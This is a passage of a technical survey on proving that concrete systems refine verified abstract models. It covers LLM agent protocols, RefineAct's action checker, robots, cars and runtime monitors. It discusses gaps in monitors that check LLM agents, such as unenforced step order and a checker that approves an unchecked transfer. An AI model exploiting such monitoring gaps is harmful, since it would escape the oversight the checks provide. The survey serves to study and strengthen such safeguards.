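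The connection to the running agents is weaker. Each agent receives its part of the protocol as a prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels and requests for undeclared locks, but does not enforce the order of steps. An agent can therefore take two locks in an order the protocol never allows. The protocol has no matching step, so it does not simulate the running system. With this monitor, 8.8% of runs with GPT-5 mini ended with agents stuck. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, using verified protocols instead of unverified ones reduced the share of stuck runs from 31.1% to 14.1%.

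Some repairs increased the differences between the verified protocol and the running agents. When TLC took too long, the language model sometimes simplified how the protocol handled retries, but the simulated tasks kept the full retry handling. The running agents could then do things that the verified protocol did not include.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in the protocol. If it accepted only the operations that the protocol allows next, the tracked positions would provide a simulation relation for these operations almost automatically. Rules such as "two agents never hold the same lock" would then carry over from the abstract model to the concrete one. Freedom from deadlock would not, because an agent can take a lock and then idle without violating the protocol's order, which may leave the others waiting forever. Proving it would again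 require an assumption about the language model's behaviour, namely that it eventually requests a permitted step.

In RefineAct, one language model translates the user's request into logical facts, and another turns these facts into a plan in which every action has a precondition and a postcondition. A program in the logic language Prolog then checks each action the agent proposes. The program can approve the action, ask the user to confirm it, send it back for revision or reject it.

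Batole and colleagues take their rules for building plans from the refinement calculus, a method for deriving correct programs from specifications. One rule allows a tool to carry out a subgoal if the tool is guaranteed to make the postcondition true whenever it is used while its precondition holds. The refinement calculus requires a proof of this guarantee, but in RefineAct the language model supplies both conditions, and the checker records the postcondition as true once it has approved the action.

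The paper's example illustrates what a proof would add. The user asks to transfer \$500 to Alice if the balance exceeds \$1,000. The plan first checks the balance and then makes the transfer, whose precondition is that the balance is known. Neither step compares the balance with \$1,000. If the balance were \$600, the checker would still allow the transfer once the user had confirmed the details. A proof that the plan refines the request would have to show that "the balance is known" implies "the balance exceeds \$1,000", which a solver would immediately refute.

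Even so, in tests on 144 simulated tasks, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% without the checks to 39% with them, and the agents also completed their tasks better. Part of the improvement may come from the plans themselves, since the agents without checks had none.

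## Robots and vehicles: continuous motion and the running system

A software agent with a typed interface either sends an email or does not, but a robot that should drive one metre may drive 0.96 or 1.05 metres, depending on its tyres, battery and the floor. If the abstract robot always moves exactly one metre, a relation that requires equal positions fails at the first step. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) cites numerical errors and noise as reasons exact matching does not suit systems with real-valued observations.

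### Matching up to an error

Approximate simulation, which Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed in the 2000s, lets the two models differ by a bounded amount. Each state has an output, such as a position in metres. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) defines an $\varepsilon$-approximate simulation as a forward simulation in which the outputs of related states are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

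Suppose we have verified that the abstract robot always stays more than $\varepsilon$ away from every forbidden position. By the usual induction, every reachable concrete state has a reachable abstract partner whose position is at most $\varepsilon$ away. If the real robot were at a forbidden position, its partner would be within $\varepsilon$ of that position, which we have ruled out. The safety margin therefore serves the same purpose as the linking requirement.

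When the robot has a goal to reach, we have to shrink the target by the margin $\varepsilon$. To show that the real robot gets within 1 metre of its charger, we have to show that the abstract robot gets within $1 - \varepsilon$ metres.

### A robot near a staircase

A robot drives along a corridor that has a mark at every metre, and a staircase begins 4.1 metres from the start. The abstract state is a whole number $a$ from 0 to 4, and each step moves the robot forward or back by one mark. The concrete state consists of the mark $m$ where the robot should be and its real position $x$. During each step, the controller corrects half of the previous error, while wheel slip adds a new error $w$ of up to 0.1 metres:

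$$x' - m' = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - m) + w, \qquad |w| \leq 0.1$$

Let $R$ hold if $a = m$ and $|x - a| \leq 0.2$. Both robots start at 0. If we write $e$ for the old error $x - m$, the obligation for each step is:

$$|e| \leq 0.2 \wedge |w| \leq 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; \left|\tfrac{1}{2}e + w\right| \leq 0.2$$

This is true because $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$. An SMT solver can prove it easily, since it contains only linear arithmetic. The relation is therefore an approximate simulation with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

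The abstract robot never goes beyond 4, so it never reaches the staircase at 4.1. But the real robot may be at 4.2 when the abstract robot is at 4. With the margin, we have to show that $a$ stays below 3.9, which fails because $a$ can be 4. If we allow the robot to go only as far as mark 3, its real position at the end of a step is at most 3.2, and it is safe.

The proof depends on the controller's corrections. If the robot drove another metre from wherever it was, the errors could add up to 1 metre after ten steps, and no fixed $\varepsilon$ would work for arbitrarily long runs. In general, if each step keeps a share $\lambda$ of the old error and adds at most $s$ of slip, the smallest suitable bound is $\varepsilon = s/(1 - \lambda)$. A controller that corrects a tenth of the error at each step would need a bound of 1 metre.

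Using a single bound $\varepsilon$ for the whole building can be wasteful. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) lets $\varepsilon$ vary with the state, so an abstract model can be precise near the stairs and coarse in an open hall.

Engineers also use approximate relations to plan with the simple model and have the real machine follow the plan. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) explains that this requires an alternating relation, because the real machine must be able to match any action planned for the simple model. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) compares a new method with an earlier one by Girard and Pappas. In its numerical example, with an error bound of $\varepsilon = 0.5$,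 the earlier method did not keep the error within the bound at all times.

### Motion between the steps

The corridor proof covers only the robot's position at the end of each step. A robot that overshoots a mark and then backs up could still fall down the stairs. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the whole movement.

Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, describes a machine and its surroundings as a hybrid program. Such programs combine ordinary instructions with differential equations:

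| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Set $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Set $x$ to any real number |
| $?Q$ | Continue only if $Q$ is true |
| $x' = f(x) \;\&\; Q$ | Let $x$ follow the equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ is true |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | Run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |

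In this logic, $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, not its value after a step. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after at least one run.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a deliberately simple car. Its position $p$ must stay positive, and its controller directly chooses the velocity $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds:

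$$\mathit{ctrl} \;\equiv\; v := *;\; ?(p + Tv > 0)$$

$$\mathit{plant} \;\equiv\; t := 0;\; \{p' = v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \leq T\}$$

The controller may choose any velocity that would keep the car at a positive position for $T$ seconds. At $p = 3$ metres and $T = 0.5$ seconds, this allows every velocity above $-6$ metres per second. The safety theorem is:

$$T > 0 \wedge p > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; [(\mathit{ctrl}; \mathit{plant})^*]\; p > 0$$

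The invariant is $p > 0$. After $t$ seconds of driving, the car is at $p + tv$. If $v$ is zero or positive, this is at least $p$. If $v$ is negative, it is at least $p + Tv$, which the controller has checked is positive. Because the equation may stop at any moment up to $T$, the proof covers every point of the movement.

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. Many differential equations have no convenient solution. For these, the prover can use differential invariants, which it checks through derivatives. For instance, a robot that follows $x' = y$ and $y' = -x$ stays at a constant distance from the origin, because the derivative of $x^2 + y^2$ is $2xy - 2yx = 0$.

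### Refinement in KeYmaera X

Differential refinement logic adds the formula $\alpha \leq \beta$. It is true in a state if every state that $\alpha$ can reach from there is also one that $\beta$ can reach. If this holds in all states for the bodies of two loops, the abstract loop can match each pass of the concrete loop and end in the same state. Equality of states is then a simulation relation. Safety carries over by a single axiom:

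$$\alpha \leq \beta \;\Rightarrow\; ([\beta]\varphi \Rightarrow [\alpha]\varphi)$$

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use this axiom to reuse proofs when a design changes. One example is a car that must stop before a point $m$. In the simpler model, the controller reacts at the exact moment when braking becomes necessary, at a distance of $v^2/2B$ from $m$, where $B$ is the braking rate. A real controller checks only every $T$ seconds, and the car may accelerate at rate $A$ until the next check. It therefore has to brake earlier, by this distance:

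$$\left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + Tv\right)$$

At 20 metres per second, with $A = 2$, $B = 5$ and $T = 0.5$, the ideal controller brakes 40 metres before $m$. The real controller may accelerate only if the car is more than 54.35 metres from $m$, because in half a second of acceleration the car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, and it then needs 44.1 metres to stop.

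Prebet and Platzer transform the simple model into the realistic one in four steps and prove a refinement for each. Most of the proof concerns only the lines that change. They also applied the method to ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X has two formulas for the safe region, one that is easy to reason about and one that an aircraft can compute quickly. Transferring the safety proof from one to the other used to take over 200 proof commands and now takes 16. The method does not work for changes that let a system do more than before, because the old model then has no matching behaviour.

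### A neural network at the wheel

In Prebet, Teuber and Platzer's main case study, one car follows another on a single lane, and a neural network controls whether the rear car brakes, idles or accelerates. The front car may brake or accelerate at any moment.

They first verified a controller that allows many choices. It may pick an acceleration if the car could keep it for $T$ seconds, then brake at its weakest guaranteed rate, and still stop at least a car length behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise it must brake. KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, however long the trip.

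They then described a second controller that receives three arbitrary numbers, as if from a network, and takes the action with the highest one. They proved that the system with this controller refines the original system if one ignores the three extra numbers. The result covers every possible network, but only because the second controller still contains the safety check. A real network has no such check, so someone must either prove that its outputs always pass the check or run the check while the car is driving.

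Prebet and colleagues tried to prove it with NCubeV, which can reason about networks and polynomial formulas together. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV had found that their network was unsafe. In the simulator's default setting, 538 of the cases led to a crash, including one that braking could have prevented. The purpose of such verification is to find situations that a few hours of test driving might miss. The refinement proof is still valid and can be reused for the next network.

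### Neural abstractions

A neural network can also be the abstract model. If the equation $x' = f(x)$ for a machine's motion is too complicated to verify, one can train a small network $N$ to approximate $f$. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, require a bound on the error throughout the region of interest $X$:

$$\forall x \in X.\; \|f(x) - N(x)\| \leq \varepsilon$$

The abstract model is $x' = N(x) + d$, where the disturbance $d$ may take any value of size up to $\varepsilon$ at any time. Every trajectory of the original system inside $X$ is also a trajectory of the abstract model, because we can choose $d = f(x) - N(x)$ at each moment.

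Here $\varepsilon$ limits the difference between rates of change, not between positions. A small difference in speed can grow into a large difference in position over time, but the abstract model allows for this drift, so the original system needs no extra safety margin. However, the abstract model may enter a forbidden area that the original system never enters.

For example, a boat might slow down according to $v' = -v^2$, with $v$ between 0 and 1. The straight line $N(v) = -v + \frac{1}{8}$ approximates $v'$ with an error of at most $\frac{1}{8}$. Two straight pieces that meet at $v = \frac{1}{2}$ can reduce the maximum error to $\frac{1}{32}$. Networks built from the common ReLU units also compute functions made of straight pieces, and training determines where the pieces meet.

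Training alternates with checks by the SMT solver dReal, whose counterexamples join the training data. Once the bound is proved, another tool computes all the states that the abstract model can reach. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe compared their method with Flow*, an established tool that works on the original equations:

| System | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s |
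| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | Failed after 1,034 s | 308 s |
| Water tank | No result | 49 s |
| Two systems with unbounded derivatives | No result | 19 s and 59 s |

The method was slower on easy systems but succeeded on all six. Its proofs cover only one to two units of time, whereas KeYmaera X's invariants cover runs of any length. The networks had at most 28 neurons, and the solver's check was the slowest part.

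*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) removed this bottleneck for larger cases. The method divides the region into boxes and replaces $f$ in each box with a linear function plus a bound on the remainder. A neural network verifier can then compare $N$ with the linear function without nonlinear arithmetic. As in CEGAR, the method checks each reported violation against the real $f$ and splits the box if the violation is spurious. It works for systems with up to seven variables and for considerably larger networks.

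### What the agent decides and what it believes

These methods describe motion in detail but usually reduce decisions to an arbitrary choice among a few options. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) instead describes decisions in detail and simplifies motion. It studies machines in which a program with explicit beliefs and goals makes the high-level decisions, ordinary control software moves the motors, and another component turns sensor data into beliefs such as "there is an obstacle".

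The usual safety property is $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues verify this instead:

$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}_{\mathit{agent}}\, \neg\mathit{bad}$$

It means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. More generally, they verify that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes is unsafe. The model checker AJPF can prove this for the agent's actual program without a model of the physical world, because it tries every combination of beliefs the sensors could produce.

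In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with one plan for stopping at obstacles and another for following a path. There are four combinations of the beliefs "obstacle" and "path". If the programmer gives the plans the wrong priority, the agent follows the path instead of stopping when it holds both beliefs. A tester could easily forget this case, but the model checker covers it.

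To conclude that the robot never hits anything, we need more than this result. Suppose these three statements are true:

- Whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, the agent believes that there is one.
- Whenever the agent believes that there is an obstacle, it orders a stop.
- Whenever the agent orders a stop, the robot halts in less than 2 metres.

AJPF can prove only the statement about the order to stop. The statement about halting requires differential dynamic logic or tests of the brakes. The statement about beliefs concerns the sensors and timing. If a belief is 0.3 seconds old and the robot drives at 2 metres per second, the obstacle may be 0.6 metres closer than the agent believes.

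A proof about a whole system can assume more about its parts than has been verified. Dennis describes a rescue rover in which each part has a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees. A proof in first-order logic shows that the contracts together imply a property of the whole rover. The contract for the part that selects destinations covers any set of positions, but the model checker verified it only for particular ones.

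### Cameras and other sensors

Nobody can easily state, let alone prove, that a camera produces the right beliefs. A common type of image network takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures, so it has about $10^{362{,}000}$ possible inputs. There is also no formula for "this picture shows a lane marking" that covers rain, shadows and worn paint.

Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, treats the camera and the network as one component that estimates the vehicle's position in its lane. The correct output is then the true position, which is known in a simulator, so he does not have to define the right answer for each picture. The abstract model of this component allows a range of estimates for each true position, chosen so that the vehicle remains safe whenever the estimates stay within it.

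The safety proof for the rest of the vehicle uses only this range. To complete the argument, Hsieh would have to prove that the real camera and network always stay within it, which would be a simulation obligation. He cannot prove this, so he tests it on samples and estimates how often it fails. He applied the approach to lane tracking, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and drones that fly in formation.

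Such a percentage is useful but weaker than a simulation relation, which has to match every step. If 99.9% of the network's estimates are within the range and it makes ten per second from the camera images, we should expect one outside the range every 100 seconds on average. The next estimate may correct a bad one before it does any harm, but the proof does not cover the vehicle after the bad estimate. The percentage also applies only to conditions like those in the samples, so a network tested on dry roads may do much worse in snow.

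### Monitors for assumptions

If nobody can prove an assumption in advance, a program can still check it while the machine is running. Dennis uses such a runtime monitor for a cruise control that receives information about whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. AJPF took over 32 minutes and explored 4,906 states to check every combination. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced this to about 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

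The same formal description produces both the environment for the model checker and the monitor for the car, so the two cannot become inconsistent. Dennis tested the approach by removing the code that overrides an unsafe driver. The faulty program still passed verification because the assumptions excluded unsafe drivers. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the violation of those assumptions.

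Dennis wrote the assumptions by hand. With ModelPlex, KeYmaera X derives the monitor from the verified model. It starts from the following question, in which $x$ stands for all the variables and $x^+$ for their values after the real system has taken a step:

$$\langle\alpha\rangle\; x = x^+$$

The formula is true if the model $\alpha$ has some run from the old values to the new ones. The prover then simplifies it until only arithmetic remains. For the controller of the simple car, the result is:

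$$p^+ = p \;\wedge\; p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\wedge\; t^+ = 0$$

The check requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity, and reset the clock. Each requirement comes from a line of the model, and the proof guarantees that the model allows any step that passes the check.

A monitor checks the step condition of a simulation on one observed step at a time. It shows only that the latest step has a match in the abstract model, whereas an ordinary proof shows in advance that every possible step does. But the monitor doesn't need access to the controller's code, so it also works when the controller is a neural network. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes doing most of the proof beforehand and using the monitor to check the parts that can't be proved without measurements.

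A monitor still depends on its measurements. If the position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the monitor for the simple car should check $p - 0.2 + Tv^+ > 0$, where $p$ is the measured position. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is only as valid as the translation from physical and neural states into the events it checks. If a camera misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same camera will miss them too. The paper also notes that some verified properties cannot be monitored. For example, no finite recording can show that a robot will never reach its charger.

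### When a monitor fires

The right response depends on whether the problem has already had a physical effect. A control monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors. Suppose the simple car's controller requests a velocity of $-7$ when $p = 3$ and $T = 0.5$. The check fails because $3 - 3.5$ is negative. The car can discard the command and use a fallback, such as a velocity of 0, which always passes the check when $p$ is positive. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback can recover from such violations, because a discarded command has no physical effect.

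Replacing a neural network's whole decision can be unnecessarily strict. Prebet and colleagues describe a shield that instead goes through the network's options in order of preference and takes the first one that passes the check.

A model monitor checks whether the world has moved as the model allows. If a car on ice slows at 2 metres per second squared and the model assumes at least 5, no fallback can undo the extra distance travelled, and a fallback that was proved safe may no longer be safe. The machine can still slow down, hand over to a person or enter some other safe mode, but there is no proof that these precautions will work. The monitor should therefore trigger as early as possible, for example when the brakes first perform worse than assumed rather than when the car is already too close.

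*Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. Alerts can also be too frequent to be useful. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the formal model so often that a full model monitor would have switched off the shield most of the time. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the shield active, but they had to accept that the cars did not move exactly as in the proof.

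### Autoware

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, combines a simulation relation with monitoring for Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving. One of its programs steers the car along a list of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed.

The concrete model describes this program and the car's motion in map coordinates. It contains sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, and treats the speed controller as a black box. The abstract model describes one waypoint as seen from the car. The car can have any curvature and acceleration that meet certain conditions, and the waypoint then moves towards the car. An abstraction function converts map coordinates into the car's coordinates.

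Ishii's proposition is that the abstract model simulates the concrete one as long as the starting state and every later command satisfy these conditions. For instance, the waypoint must lie close to the arc along which the car is steering, and there must be enough distance left to reach the target speed. KeYmaera X proved two properties of the abstract model. The car stays close to its arc, and whenever it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range. From any reachable state with the waypoint ahead and the car moving forwards, there is also some sequence of commands that reaches the waypoint. ($\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from the waypoint here, not an error between the models.)

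Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, with a simple simulator and with AWSIM, which models physics in more detail. He divided the recordings into over 4,600 short stretches, each leading to one waypoint. These are the results for a distance of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state outside the conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
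| All conditions satisfied, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions satisfied, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some condition violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Some condition violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The recorded behaviour fits the verified model for roughly four fifths of the stretches, and the proof does not apply to the rest. When Ishii reduced the distance to 0.05 metres, the share of stretches that satisfied everything and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% and 43.7%, so the experiment also measures how accurately Autoware drives.

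No car missed a waypoint while satisfying all the conditions, at any setting. This is encouraging, but the proof does not imply it, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware chooses them. A script checked the recordings afterwards, so no fallback took over during the runs. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run during driving but leaves this for later work. Seven tasks with the simple simulator and 19 with AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and the percentages exclude them.

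### The requirement gap and the model gap

The highway study shows how a proof can fail to fit the system. In the written specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it only lowers a target speed by 5. If the car is driving at 10 with a target of 20, braking changes the target to 15, so the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues discovered this by examining the agents by hand, and had to train a new network with real braking before their proofs applied.

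A mismatch of this kind between model and world is called a model gap. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* distinguishes it from the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down. Suppose a proof shows that a hospital robot never touches anyone. If the robot blocks an emergency exit for an hour, it still satisfies the requirement, but nobody would call its behaviour acceptable.

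A simulation proof lies between these two gaps. It can show that the detailed model satisfies the written requirement in every situation the model allows. Adding detail lets the model cover more situations, such as wet floors as well as dry ones, but the proof still cannot show that nothing important is missing, because it applies only to what the model includes. The paper argues that, for systems in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Even an initially accurate model becomes outdated as brakes wear and roads change.

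Monitors help with the model gap by turning assumptions into checks the machine can run. But they cover only the assumptions someone has identified, and a monitor derived from a model can miss whatever the model omits. The paper therefore recommends reviewing these monitors and adding independent measurements. For example, a separate distance sensor could reveal a fault that both the camera and its monitor missed.

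Monitors help less with the requirement gap. The hospital robot at the emergency exit violates none of its conditions, so no alarm sounds, and the problem goes unnoticed until a person objects. Someone then has to write a new requirement, such as "never wait within 2 metres of an exit". If the abstract model does not represent exits, they must also extend it and prove the simulation relation again.
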